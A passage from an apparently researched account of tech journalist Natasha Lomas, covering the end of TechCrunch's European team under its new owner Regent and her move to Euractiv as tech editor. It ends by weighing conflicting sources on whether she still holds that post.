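Lomas used her statement to look for work, saying she wanted a new home for her "public interest reporting" and inviting editors interested in her byline, or just in a conversation about future possibilities, to get in touch. Waugh printed the statement on 9 June next to the news of her Euractiv job, but Lomas must have written it before she had the job, or at least before she could announce it.

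Lomas said she had covered startups and tech policy at TechCrunch, and would take with her to her next job thousands of conversations with people building technology or "otherwise shaping the future", in fields including AI, health, climate and fundamental rights. She argued that reporting on digital technology remained vital, largely because the technology is more widely distributed than ever while its effects are still uneven and sometimes sharp.

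The argument fits her reporting. The patients in the DeepMind affair and the Norwegian in her March article were not customers who had chosen a product and could switch to another. Dillet gave a different reason for doing the job. He wrote in his farewell that he had made private information public to level the playing field for newcomers, and had explained the startup world to educate entrepreneurs, investors and policymakers. Butcher argued that podcasts by venture capitalists could not replace journalists with no stake in the companies they covered.

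Most of the public regret was about startups. Andrey Korchak, a founder of the fintech company Monite, told Sifted that he had used a TechCrunch article in his sales pitches and that it had brought in American investors. Chad West, a former head of communications at the banking app Revolut, called the closure "a gut punch to the ecosystem". West also praised reporters for challenging companies when necessary, but he and several of the others quoted had worked in publicity, and they regretted losing a good route to American readers and money. None of the people Sifted quoted mentioned privacy or regulation, the part of TechCrunch's European coverage that was most distinctively Lomas's and that companies had less reason to miss.

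### Regent's answer

TechCrunch and Regent had not responded to Sifted by the time it published. Regent's chairman, Michael Reinstein, then answered on TechCrunch, where he now had the title of publisher. Tobitt (2025) reported on 12 June, in *Techcrunch owner says he is ‘doubling down’ on Europe after staff axed*, that Reinstein had called reports of a withdrawal from Europe "flat-out wrong" and described the changes as "realignment and reinforcement". He also rejected as "patently false" the suggestion that the new owners thought international coverage unessential, a claim almost identical to Dillet's.

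Reinstein's plan for European coverage depended on Foundry, a publisher that Regent had bought a week before TechCrunch. Foundry owns PC World, Macworld, InfoWorld and Tech Advisor. Reinstein did not dispute that the old team had gone, but said Foundry's network of journalists across Europe would work with TechCrunch.

Former staff were angry. Catherine Shu, a senior reporter until 2024, said she was shocked by the cruelty of such a post only weeks after the layoffs. John Biggs, a former editor-at-large, accused Reinstein of wanting cheaper writers and urged Europeans not to give TechCrunch interviews. Robin Wauters, who left TechCrunch in 2012 and later co-founded a competing site, Tech.eu, told people not to believe the claim.

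The journalist Andrii Degeler made the more useful objection. He respected Foundry's titles but pointed out that each has a narrow focus, such as consumer products, business computing or a particular corporate job, and he doubted that any had a fraction of the lost team's expertise in European tech. Lomas's career partly supports this. Foundry's subjects are close to the ones she covered at silicon.com and CNET UK, and she wasn't reporting regularly on data protection cases and EU legislation until she had been at TechCrunch for years. Foundry's reporters could presumably learn the subject too, but it would take them more than a few weeks.

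The cuts may have had a commercial reason, although Reinstein did not give one in the passages Tobitt quotes. Waugh cites estimates from the analytics firm Semrush that TechCrunch's monthly visitors fell from 12.12 million in September 2024 to 9.4 million in April 2025. Another firm, Similarweb, estimated that 58% of visits in May came from the United States and 5% from the United Kingdom. A new owner seeking savings at a free site funded by advertising, sponsorship and events might well start with the European payroll. But British visits are a poor measure of the European team's value, since part of its job was to tell Americans about Europe.

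### Tech editor at Euractiv

Lomas found the Euractiv job quickly. She was still looking for work when she wrote her farewell statement around the start of May. In their reports on Butcher's exit on 2 June, BusinessCloud wrote that Euractiv had appointed her and Silicon Canals wrote that she had joined, so she may have started in May or been about to start.

It was a bad time to look for a job in technology journalism. Business Insider was cutting more than 100 jobs, including those of at least two technology reporters in Britain. Startup publications had few jobs to offer either. The founder of Silicon Canals wrote that advertising, events and the other usual sources of income could no longer reliably support a tech site, and believed that The Next Web, once a large competitor, was down to two freelance reporters.

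Lomas already knew Euractiv as a competitor from the dispute over the AI Act's codes of practice. At Euractiv she no longer had to fit regulation in among coverage of funding rounds and new apps. At TechCrunch she had often explained European law to founders and investors, many of them American. Euractiv is written largely for people who work in or around the EU institutions, who need less explanation of what a directive is and more news about who is trying to amend it.

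A tech editor at a news site usually decides with reporters which stories to pursue, then edits and fact-checks their drafts. Many also write articles themselves. The announcements of Lomas's appointment do not make clear how Euractiv divided this work. Tech news in this period included the Commission's fine against X and the 2026 changes to the AI Act, but nothing public connects her with particular articles on either.

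Articles under her name at Euractiv are also hard to find. This is less surprising for an editor than for a reporter, because a story normally names its writer but not the editor who commissioned it or rewrote its opening. Bylines are therefore a much weaker guide to her work after April 2025 than before.

Lomas has also freelanced. Waugh reported in June 2025 that Lomas had announced freelance work together with the Euractiv post, and her speaker biography for MWC Barcelona lists The New World among her outlets. The New World is a British weekly on politics and culture that was called The New European until 2025. The biography includes no dates or subjects for her articles there, and some may have appeared under the old name.

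### Her present position

Two undated pages give different accounts of Lomas's current job. The MWC biography describes her as Euractiv's tech editor. The staff directory The Org lists her as "Tech Editor" at Euractiv at the top of her profile, but the text below describes her as a freelance journalist and editor who "previously" held the Euractiv post.

The biography that introduces Lomas as Euractiv's tech editor was most likely written for MWC in March 2026, or possibly for a later show, because she was still writing for TechCrunch after the 2025 show ended. Unless the biography was already out of date, she stayed in the post for at least about nine months.

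The Org's profile is harder to interpret. It may mean that she has left Euractiv to freelance and the heading is out of date, or it may be a clumsy summary of someone who does both, as she had from the beginning. The sentence that puts Euractiv in the past also covers silicon.com, where she worked before 2012, and looks more like a compressed CV than an announcement that she had left. The directory doesn't list her in any team or office at Euractiv, which could mean that she has left or just that nobody filled in the chart.

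The MWC biography is the better evidence, since conferences normally get these texts from the speakers or their employers. It supports calling her Euractiv's tech editor from about May 2025 until at least early 2026. It is uncertain whether she still holds the post in December 2026, but a current Euractiv staff list or a recent, dated article would settle this.
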